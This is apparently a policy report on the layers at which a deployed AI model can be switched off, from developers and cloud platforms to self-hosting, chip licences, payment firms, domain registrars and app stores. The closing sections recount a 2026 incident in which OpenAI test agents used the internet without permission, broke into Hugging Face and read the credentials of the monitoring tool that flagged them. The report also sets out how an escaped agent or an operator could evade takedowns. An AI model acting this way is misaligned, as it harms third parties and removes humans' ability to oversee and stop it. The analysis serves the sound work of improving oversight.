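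This arrangement works well for a bank whose credentials have been stolen, because the bank wants to stop the thief, but poorly when the customer is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the offender. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible customers, so its choice of customers matters a great deal.

Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without anyone storing their traffic. On Bedrock, this exemption runs until 31 December 2026. By Anthropic's reasoning, these customers are harder to monitor while it lasts.

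### Claude on classified networks

The developer has the least control when the customer is a military. The Pentagon used Claude on classified networks through a partner company's platform. Anthropic refused to drop two contractual bans, on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute led to the supply-chain risk designation. Anthropic challenged the designation, and two courts initially disagreed about whether to suspend the Pentagon's actions, Newsday reported.

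According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court on 22 April, the company can do almost nothing to a model already running on these networks. It has "no back door or remote kill switch", and its staff cannot log in to change or disable the model. Anthropic also cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it can enforce its bans only through the contract and might never find out if the Pentagon broke them.

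Anthropic says it cannot secretly update the model either. The government tests and approves every version before using it, and can examine any aspect of its behaviour. The partner whose platform hosts the model presumably also has to co-operate in any update. Anthropic engineers with security clearance may work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gives them access and supervises them.

Pentagon officials were not reassured. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and might disable Claude or secretly alter it before or during military operations. In a later declaration, he listed ways he thought the company could affect a model before and after delivery.

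Anthropic's account is a strong answer to the fear of a remote shutdown, though it comes from a company trying to win a lawsuit. It is a weaker answer to fears about the next version, because Anthropic accepts that it can influence a model before the Pentagon deploys it. It has already trained Claude Gov models to work with classified material that ordinary versions may refuse to handle, which shows that a developer can change what a model refuses for a particular customer.

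Government testers would probably notice if a new version refused routine military work. They would have more trouble finding a fault designed to appear only in rare circumstances. A developer could also stop supplying new versions, which testing can't prevent. If Anthropic did so, the Pentagon could keep using its old copy, but that copy would fall behind as other models improved.

Anthropic replies that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's contract and kept quiet. It also points out that Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted its services for up to six more months, and that Michael wrote of being "very close" to a deal the day after Hegseth's formal finding. Both facts make it hard to believe that officials expected imminent sabotage. But the Pentagon would depend on any outside developer for new versions of its model, and that includes OpenAI, which agreed to supply the military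 after the break with Anthropic.

### Resellers and routing services

Another company often stands between the cloud platform and the user. A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, usually as part of its own software. A routing service offers many developers' models through one API and can choose among them by price, speed or availability.

Suppose the insurer had bought its claims agent from a software company, which used a routing service that bought Claude on Bedrock. AWS would see the routing service's account, and the routing service would see the software company. Only the software company would necessarily know that the requests came from an insurer. Anthropic might not see the routing service, the software company or the insurer.

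If AWS noticed something dangerous in this traffic, it could suspend the routing service, which would also cut off the service's innocent customers. Otherwise it would have to ask the routing service to find the culprit, and the routing service would have to ask the software company. OpenAI's services agreement follows the second approach, but OpenAI can act against one user only if it can tell that user's requests from everyone else's.

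Google has tried to solve part of this problem by contract. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, companies that resell its most advanced models must impose equivalent duties on their own customers. They must also give Google rights it can enforce directly against those customers, even though Google has no contract with them. Google still has to identify a customer before it can enforce those rights.

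Resellers have good reasons to keep their customers' names from developers. Cognition, the coding company that bought Windsurf, welcomed Anthropic's new monitoring system because "customer data and identities never leave our side". A developer that knew the names could also try to win those customers for itself.

Intermediaries also make it easier to change suppliers. If AWS suspended the routing service, the service could get the same Claude model from Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* says customers can use several platforms and switch between them when one fails. If Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere, the routing service could send the requests to another developer's model, perhaps without the insurer noticing.

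A routing service could also be well placed to stop a user. It may see one user's requests to five developers, each of which sees only its own share. It could cut off the user's access to all five developers' models at once by closing one account. But it earns money from every request, and the user could sign up with a competitor or go straight to the developers.

### The claims agent again

In the original example, the insurer used its first model through its cloud provider's platform and its second through another developer's API. Much depends on the platform, as three different faults show.

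If the insurer's agent wrongly rejects genuine claims, any of the suppliers could cut off the model it provides, but none is likely to know there is a reason to. Abuse monitoring is designed to detect activity such as cyber-attacks and the use of stolen credentials. A letter refusing to pay a vet's bill looks like ordinary insurance work, even to a developer that can read it. The insurer's staff and customers are the ones who might notice the mistake.

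A thief who steals the insurer's credentials and uses the first model to attack other companies is easier to spot. The cloud provider might notice and suspend the insurer's access on a platform like Bedrock, and the developer could do the same on one like Foundry. If the insurer used Anthropic's new monitoring system, the insurer itself would receive the warning and could cancel the stolen credentials while keeping its own access. If a supplier cut off the whole account, the claims agent would switch to its second model.

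Finally, the developer might learn from another customer that its model approves a certain kind of forged invoice. On Foundry, the developer could withdraw the model on its own and use the contact details from Microsoft to warn the insurer. On Bedrock, it would need AWS to withdraw the model, and perhaps to pass on the warning too. If the insurer had bought the agent through a software company and a routing service, the warning would have to go through both. The routing service might already have switched to another model by then, which would stop new mistakes, but the insurer still wouldn't know to recheck the claims it had already paid.

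## Models that no supplier can switch off

Suppose the insurer wants to stop depending on suppliers, so it downloads an open-weight model, buys a server to run it, and connects its claims software to that server. No developer, cloud provider or routing service can withdraw this model, because none of them helps to run it. The insurer can still switch the agent off, and the payments company can still refuse the agent's instructions.

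### Running a model without permission

A model's weights are files. The owner copies them to a local disk, and a program called an inference server loads them into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. The claims software sends its requests to this server at an address inside the company. Once the files are in place, the model would keep working without an internet connection.

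A downloaded model also works without an API key that a developer could revoke. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running a large Chinese model with the free inference program vLLM, puts the word "EMPTY" where the key would go. According to *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the company Umans has run Kimi K3 since the day its weights came out, without a deal with the developer, Moonshot AI.

Some models come with code that the owner also has to run. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is one of them, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer. A developer could in theory hide a request for permission in such code. But the owner can read the code before running it, keep using an old version, and block the server's access to the internet.

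### Fitting a model on one server

The size of a model is the number of its weights, also called parameters. Storing each parameter in 4 bits takes half a byte, so a model with one trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500,000,000,000 bytes

One common type of server has eight accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. The model fills less than half of that, which leaves plenty of room for the text it is processing.

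Kimi K2.6 has one trillion parameters and runs on this kind of server. Its 4-bit files take up 594 gigabytes on disk, and Discoverer estimates that they need about 640 gigabytes of memory. The simple calculation gives too low a figure partly because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision.

The strongest open-weight model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much larger. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the same calculation gives 1,400 gigabytes. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) lists its size as 1,561 gigabytes, which is also what Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured for the files of the earlier Kimi K3.

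That is too much for the server in the example. But Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on a newer server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which have 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total. vLLM warns in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" on such a machine, and says that two servers of the older type also work. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, which makes sense for a company with many customers but is probably more than a claims agent needs.

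One server can be enough for an office. *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node* (Yoneda, 2026) describes tuning GLM-5.1, a somewhat smaller Chinese model, on a server of the older type. Before the tuning, nine in ten answers began within 59 seconds; afterwards, nine in ten began within 3.8 seconds. A server with newer chips met all of Yoneda's targets with 90 users.

Runpod rents out a server with eight B300 chips for about $72 an hour, or roughly $52,000 for 30 days. An insurer could afford this, but few individuals could. Smaller models run on much cheaper machines. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

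### A gap of months

The gap between open-weight and closed models is much less than several years. If it were that long, a developer or government could still control the most capable AI by controlling the closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached it. The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison for cyber-attack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

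| Comparison | Date | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, Amazon's Ergo, the best American model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

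These figures may understate the gap. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data.

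A US government order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. If the government had kept it offline permanently, anyone with the right server could still have run a model of similar general ability less than five months later. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scores higher than Fable 5, and Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, matches it. The order was about cyber-attacks, however, and Epoch AI's longer gap for cyber-attack ability would put the equivalent date around the turn of the year.

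Open-weight models can already do harm, even though closed models are more capable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes' code was public, but users had not yet received the updates.

An open-weight model that trails the best models by six months, or even a year, would probably be good enough for the insurer, because reading invoices doesn't require the most capable one.

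### Deleting the download

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Hugging Face could remove them, and people who hadn't downloaded the model would have to look elsewhere. But the insurer's copy would keep working, and anyone with a copy, which fits on a two-terabyte disk, could put it online again.

Removal would have to come very soon after release to make much difference. Discoverer tells its users to allow two to four hours for downloading the smaller K2.6. Even later removal would make the model harder to find for people with only a mild interest.

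### Ending the licence

Open-weight models come with a licence that sets out what users may do with them. Kimi K2.6 has a modified version of the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in software. The standard MIT licence has no clause for withdrawing the permission it grants. Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi K3.1 Pro, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a separate licence for that model.

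Even where a developer can end a licence, the software on the user's machine does not check whether the licence is still valid. The developer would have to find the user and go to court. An insurer would probably stop using the model anyway, because its lawyers and auditors would insist, but ending the licence would not stop a criminal.

### Rented machines and account termination

Many people who "self-host" a model run it on somebody else's machines. Umans, for instance, runs some of its Kimi K3 service on AWS. If the insurer rented a server from Runpod, the developer could no longer switch off the model, but Runpod could still terminate the insurer's account.

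It is hard for a hosting company to know when to cut off a customer. Runpod describes a dedicated server as "Your pod, your controls", in contrast to the service in which Runpod runs the model itself. If Runpod closes a customer's account, the customer can download the weights again and rent another server. Runpod estimates that setting one up takes about an hour, and a customer with a standby copy would need less time.

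### Courts and seizure

A court can order the owner to switch the model off. Such an order works well against the insurer, which has an address, a licence to sell insurance and a lot to lose. The court would apply the law on the insurer's conduct, since rules for AI developers, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, mostly don't cover the insurer.

If the owner ignores the order, police can seize the server. This stops that machine completely, and losing the accelerators hurts the owner more than losing the files, because accelerators are expensive and the files are easy to replace. But officers need to know where the machine is and have jurisdiction there, and they may also take unrelated data stored on the same server. Neither an order nor a seizure affects copies of the model that other people hold.

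### A switch inside the chip

Some researchers have proposed building controls into AI chips. In one version, a chip would need a new digital licence every few weeks, and would slow down or stop if none arrived. The manufacturer or a government could then disable a server without knowing where it was, provided they knew which chip's licence to withhold.

This is the only measure here that would let an outsider remotely switch off a privately owned machine. It would not cover accelerators that companies already own unless manufacturers could add the control through a mandatory software update. Every important manufacturer would also have to take part. vLLM reports that Kimi K3 runs on both AMD's and Nvidia's accelerators, and buyers who wanted to avoid the control would look for a third supplier.

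A chip licence is also imprecise. The chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is paying vets' bills or attacking a hospital, so refusing a licence would stop everything the server was doing. Anyone who stole the keys for issuing licences could hold many data centres to ransom. European governments that don't want foreigners to be able to switch off their AI systems would have particular reason to object, because American companies design most of these chips.

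### Last resorts against an uncontrolled AI

All of these measures except the chip licence are fairly useless if nobody knows where the copies are. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, considers the extreme case of an AI system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three responses that one country might in principle carry out quickly and alone.

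The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploding far above the ground produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a very wide area. An American test above the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii. A pulse strong enough to destroy data centres would also hit hospitals and water pumps, and some shielded machines might still survive.

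Shutting down the global internet would be less violent but still enormously harmful. It would also be hard, because the network has many cables and alternative routes and no central switch. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* points out that a system like this might copy itself to every server it could reach before people could act. A shutdown would stop it from spreading, but a self-hosted copy would keep running, just as the insurer's would with the cable unplugged.

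The remaining option is "tool AI", a specialised program that people would release to hunt down the uncontrolled system or take away its computing power. They would have to trust that it worked better than the safeguards that had just failed and would not become a second problem.

None of the three is reliable and each could do catastrophic damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the findings. Vermeer describes the analysis as preliminary, but it is a good reason to work on measures that take effect earlier, while people still know where a system is running.

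Officials would also want to know who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyber-attack by AI agents, participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They found they needed to find out where the attack came from before they could shape an international response. Open-weight models would make this harder, because identifying the model would not identify the person who started it.

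### Irreversible release and independent users

Nobody can recall a published model, so critics focus on the decision to publish. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that, in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible military or terrorist uses. Better training before release would help only to a point, because users can retrain a model to remove its refusals.

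An irreversible release can also hurt well-meaning owners. Moonshot has no list of the companies running Kimi K3.1 Pro, so if the model turned out to approve a certain kind of forged invoice, the insurer would have to find the announcement of the flaw on its own.

Defenders of open weights point out that customers who depend on a supplier can lose access to their model. A company running a model on its own server would have kept it through a mistaken suspension like Belo's or a sanctions cut-off like Nayara's.

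When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, it first tried hosted American models. Their safety filters blocked the work because it involved large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). The company switched to a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2. Outlook Business reported that this also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company.

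This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model without a supplier's filters, but weaker evidence that everyone should have one. Developers can approve trusted security teams in advance, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, and Hugging Face is probably well known enough to qualify. But Thomas Wolf, one of its founders, argued that defenders need strong models within hours or even minutes of an attack, which leaves no time to apply. Small companies may never get approval. The approved users of Mythos 5 lost access for two weeks or more in June 2026 when the government intervened, which could not have happened with a copy on their own machines.

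Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that limits on closed models no longer achieve much in cybersecurity. That goes too far if defenders use the delay before attackers have an equally good open model. In six months, a software company can find and fix many flaws with a closed model. But the delay has been shrinking. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and, according to The Decoder, has warned that defenders now have less time to prepare.

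Developers can delay losing the ability to withdraw a model by selling access to it before they publish its weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own services in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Before it released them, it could still have withdrawn the model from everyone if a customer had found a serious problem.

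## Payment firms, domain registrars and app stores

Moonshot AI can't switch off a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on somebody else's server. But anyone who wants to sell access to that copy needs a way to take payments, a web address, and perhaps a phone app. Payment firms, domain registrars and app stores supply these, and any of them can refuse.

A payment firm can cut off an AI service's income, a registrar can remove the domain name that leads people to its server, and an app store can prevent new installations. None of them controls the server, so the service can keep running even if all three act. Their actions stop it completely only if the operator gives up.

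### Cutting off the money

To accept cards, a business needs a payment processor, which has to follow the rules of networks such as Visa and Mastercard. If a network objects to the business, changing processors may not help.

In late 2010 Visa, MasterCard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun to publish secret US diplomatic cables. The website stayed online, partly through copies on other servers. But WikiLeaks said it had lost 95 per cent of its donations, worth more than $20 million, and within a year it suspended publication to fight the payment blockade, according to Finextra's *Icelandic court orders Valitor to process WikiLeaks donations*. Supporters could still give through intermediaries such as the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

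In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court gave Valitor, the local company that had processed card payments to WikiLeaks, 15 days to resume them or face daily fines of nearly $7,000. WikiLeaks had waited more than two years for a ruling that could restore its income. Reports conflict on whether Valitor complied. VINnews reported that card donations had resumed after an Icelandic ruling, while News Sniffer's *Iceland court orders Visa & Mastercard partner Valitor to pay $10mn* says Valitor failed to comply. In 2019 a lower court ordered Valitor to pay about $10 million in compensation, and the company reportedly planned to appeal.

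Payment firms can also change what a business sells without closing it. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reported that in July 2025 Steam, the largest store for PC games, removed some adult games and told developers to meet payment processors' standards. Later that month itch.io, a smaller store for independent games, delisted more than 20,000 titles, according to Notebookcheck. The store soon began relisting the free ones.

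Mastercard denied seeking the removal of particular games. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that processors had cited a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores payment processors and adult content* (2025). A developer whose legal game was removed could therefore complain to Valve, the processor or Mastercard, and each could say another was responsible.

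Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and generate pictures, had the same trouble two months earlier. Some users had used the site to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Its card processor stopped serving it on 22 May 2025, a day earlier than announced and without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Users could no longer pay by card for memberships or the site's currency for generating images. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week.

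Civitai also banned models that imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment firms. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. By October Civitai had set up a separate site that accepted cards and excluded explicit images, which remained available on the original site. The payment firms had made one kind of abuse less convenient, but they had not shut down Civitai or made the models unavailable.

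### Suspending a domain name

A domain name lets a browser look up the numerical address of a server. The site's owner rents the name from a registrar, and a company called a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .net. If the registrar or the registry suspends the name, the lookup fails. The server still works at its numerical address, and the owner can connect a new name to it.

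Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court let it seize the domain of a website relied on by a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Members had collected exposed customer credentials for AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and found ways round the safeguards. They resold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities.

The four people Microsoft later named appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, where a Virginia court has little power over them. But one of the group's web addresses ended in .net, and Verisign, which runs the .net registry, is based in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) used this as one argument for the court's jurisdiction. The complaint also says some of the group's software reached other companies' AI services, so Microsoft could not have ended the whole business by cancelling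 its own customers' stolen keys.

The seizure and the lawsuit set members against each other, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame colleagues. Microsoft says in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that it disrupted the group's service, but concedes that "no disruption is complete in one day". It gives no figure for how much abuse continued.

### How long takedowns last

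Better measurements exist for "booters", websites that sell attacks that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. Customers pay a few dollars a month and need little skill. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of domain seizures by police in several countries. The researchers had helped police monitor the market before the seizures and ran the page that visitors to the seized domains saw.

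| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that lost a domain | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20 to 40 per cent | Minimal |

The seizures hurt the booters more than those return times suggest. Nearly half of the first group never came back, and those that did had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, even though most had chosen a name close to the old one. But attacks fell for only about six weeks at most. Police also arrested several suspects and set up fake booters to make customers nervous, so the seizures alone may not explain the fall.

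Operators adapted too. American registrars had handled 88 per cent of the domains in the first wave but only 69 per cent in the second. Some operators kept spare domains ready. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that after an earlier round of seizures, in December 2018, one booter switched to a domain registered six months before. Within three days the new domain was among the million most popular websites.

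An illegal AI reseller that advertises to the public might lose visitors in much the same way. A reseller with a few business customers would lose far less, because it could send them the new address and they would only have to change a line in their software.

Cutting off several services at once can do more than cutting off one. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people online and sometimes in person. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal dropped the forum in 2016, and its domain registrar dropped it in 2021 after giving it 14 days to find another. Neither step reduced the forum's overall activity.

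In autumn 2022, after a public campaign, companies that protected the forum from attacks withdrew their services, as did the provider of one of its domains. Several large network operators also stopped carrying its traffic at times. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and again in October. It survived, but its activity and traffic fell by about half. That is a worthwhile reduction for a harassment forum, though its most committed members were more likely to stay. Half of the core members left, compared with around 87 per cent of casual users.

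### Removing an app

In January 2025 a US law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores on 18 January. TikTok also shut down its own service at 10.30 that evening but restored it about 14 hours later, according to Dexerto's *When did TikTok return to the App Store?*. TikTok's own shutdown reached its 170 million American users, while the store removal mainly affected people who wanted to install the app. (Parler's users likewise kept a working app until AWS cut off its servers.)

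TikTok stayed out of the stores for 26 days. During that time it urged Android users to install the app from its website, as Kowatek's *TikTok is back on the App Store and the Play Store* reported. Apple and Google brought it back on 13 February, after the US attorney general assured them in a letter that the government would not enforce the ban immediately. A longer absence would have hurt TikTok more, because people replace their phones and an app without updates eventually stops working properly.

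Regulators have tried the same approach with AI. DeepSeek's chatbot disappeared from Italian app stores in late January 2025, after Italy's privacy regulator began asking how the company used people's data. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek on 6 May to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China, meet the EU's conditions for such transfers, or withdraw its apps. DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU, did none of these.

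On 27 June Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, formally notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The companies had to consider the notice promptly but could refuse, and both did, according to her annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. She planned to file a complaint against the refusals and could then start a dispute-settlement procedure.

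Even a successful block would have left DeepSeek's website up and would not have affected people running its open-weight models on their own machines. Self-hosting matters less here, because Kamp objected to data going to China and a self-hosted model need not send any.

Apple had more success by threatening to remove an app. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X, which includes it, until Musk dealt with the problem. Apple left both apps in its store but privately told the developers to improve their moderation. It rejected an updated version of Grok, warned that it might remove the app, and approved a later version, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. NBC News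 later found far fewer such images than in January but still documented dozens of cases in a month.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first governments to go further and block Grok nationally, and the Philippines followed. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks, once regulators had confirmed that X had added safeguards. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reported that Indonesia restored access "conditionally" on 1 February, after X promised in writing to obey the country's laws. A national block affects people who already have the app, whereas removing the app from a store does not. It also cuts off everyone in the country who was using Grok for something harmless, but it does not affect users elsewhere.

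### Reach without a hearing

The best argument for using these companies is that they can put pressure on an operator that no cloud provider serves. The web forum Kiwi Farms had lost access to hundreds of hosting companies by 2019 and was still growing. No developer or cloud provider can cut off somebody who sells access to an unfiltered open-weight model from a private server, but that seller probably wants to accept card payments. A payment firm or registrar can act without finding the server, and a commercial service that loses most of its customers may become unprofitable.

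The same reach makes mistakes and political pressure more serious. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Beat the Financial Blockade* says the card companies cut off WikiLeaks after unofficial government pressure, although American law protected what it published. If that is right, officials used private companies to get a result they might not have won in court. The foundation supported WikiLeaks and is hardly neutral, but the card companies acted without a court order, which is a problem whoever asked for the blockade.

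App stores also apply their rules unevenly. According to AppleInsider's *Senators tell Apple to remove X Grok from App Store*, the senators who wanted Grok removed complained that both stores had quickly dropped ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers. The senators called the app harmless. A store has commercial and political reasons to treat a small developer differently from Elon Musk.

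Christakis objects to the DeepSeek notice because it left Apple and Google to settle a difficult legal question. He also doubts that Kamp identified the right violation, since under EU guidance a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not "transferring" it. When a company has no EU base and refuses to co-operate, he would let authorities issue a binding order that the recipient can appeal, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. An order would be slower than a notice, but DeepSeek's app was still in the German stores months after the notice.

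Microsoft's case suggests that a takedown can go through a court and still be quick. A judge considered the evidence before Microsoft took the website. The filings stayed sealed until January 2025, so the defendants probably had no chance to reply beforehand, but they could contest the order afterwards. No judge was involved when WikiLeaks and the game developers lost their income.

A site can still replace a provider that a court orders to drop it. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson doubt that orders against one service provider after another would close a forum like Kiwi Farms unless the authorities could also arrest or otherwise deter the people who maintain it.

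### An agent with no app or domain

Colgan and colleagues imagine an escaped agent that breaks into hospitals and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. It would be harder to stop, because it has no app for a store to remove and can reach other machines by their numerical addresses. Seizing a domain would help only if the agent depended on one, for example to receive instructions. A seizure can cut off simple software. Vu and colleagues found a program that was still sending requests to a seized booter months later. A capable agent would probably notice that the address had failed and look for another.

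Payment firms have a better chance. A bank could freeze the accounts that receive the supposed fees, and a card company could decline the charges for any machines the agent rents. The cloud provider might then suspend the account for an unpaid bill, though the agent could run for days or weeks first. The agent could also switch to cryptocurrency, as booter operators did after PayPal closed their accounts in 2017. Those operators lost significant revenue, so cutting off payments might slow an agent that needed money to expand, but it would not affect one running entirely on stolen computers.

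The insurer's payments company can stop the claims agent from paying anyone, wherever the model runs. But it can't stop the agent from wrongly rejecting claims, because the insurer doesn't send it rejected claims.

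## Which layer is fastest and most complete

No layer is always fastest or most complete. The deploying firm can usually stop the largest part of one workload, while the developer can withdraw a model from many customers at once. The cloud provider can act against a customer who refuses to stop. In the documented cases, though, the total time depended less on which layer acted than on how long people took to notice the problem and agree to act.

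Stopping a system takes five steps: detecting a problem, tracing it to a particular system, deciding to stop that system, delivering the order to whoever controls the switch, and carrying it out. The last step, which is what people usually picture when they talk about a kill switch, is rarely the longest. In June 2026, Anthropic's withdrawal of two models reached Amazon's cloud about four hours after the government's letter, which followed a day of calls and demands. AWS complained to Parler for weeks before taking it offline with a day's notice. Microsoft acted against the Israeli intelligence unit seven weeks after the press reported what the unit was storing, and disabling the services presumably took little of that time.

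### OpenAI's warnings, May to July 2026

The most complete record of the five steps comes from the July 2026 incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August technical report gives many of the times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no decision to stop |
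| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test of hacking skills | Stopping the test was "not required" |
| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of a software service that the agents had overloaded | OpenAI took the service offline and replaced it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It ended the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face still did not know whose model was responsible | It published what it knew |
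| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the intrusion | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12.03 | Responders began stopping the test at 17.37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | It told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 23 to 29 July | Work on the main model's whole family had apparently stopped by the 23rd, but one more version turned up | OpenAI shut that version down on the 29th |

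The agents first took credentials from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04.38 on 11 July. Their last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), came at 14.14 on 13 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, more than eight days after the intrusion began and almost six days after it ended.

Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert. They needed roughly another six to thirty hours to block it completely (the technical report gives the day of the complete block but not the hour). Even if they needed the full thirty hours, noticing the problem took about 85 per cent of the time between the first theft and the complete block.

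The five and a half hours went to investigating the alert as well as deciding what to do. In that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. These included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Measured from 27 June, deciding was the longest step. Responders had an alert and had traced it to the right test, but 22 days passed before OpenAI permanently stopped that kind of test. The company was willing to pause a model when it recognised a problem. On 20 July it described pausing another unreleased model that had got out of its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

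Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI might have restarted it too soon. In early July, OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests but restarted them before it understood what the agents had been doing, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Part of the explanation is that different teams held the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the 5 July response did not realise the significance of what another team had seen in late May. The company also admits, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it first understood the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security issue. A security team that finds a weakness will naturally fix it, as OpenAI's did on 5 and 6 July, but it may not ask why the company's own agents keep looking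 for weaknesses.

### The victim knew first

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that Hugging Face's own response was also delayed.

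Blocking the intrusion did not stop the agents. Between 13 and 19 July they turned to OpenAI's internal systems, and only OpenAI could shut down the test that was running them. They had also used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack. Modal could presumably have shut down that application, but the agents had other routes.

The Decoder reported that the FBI learned of the intrusion before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. At that point, therefore, nobody could tell the FBI which company to contact.

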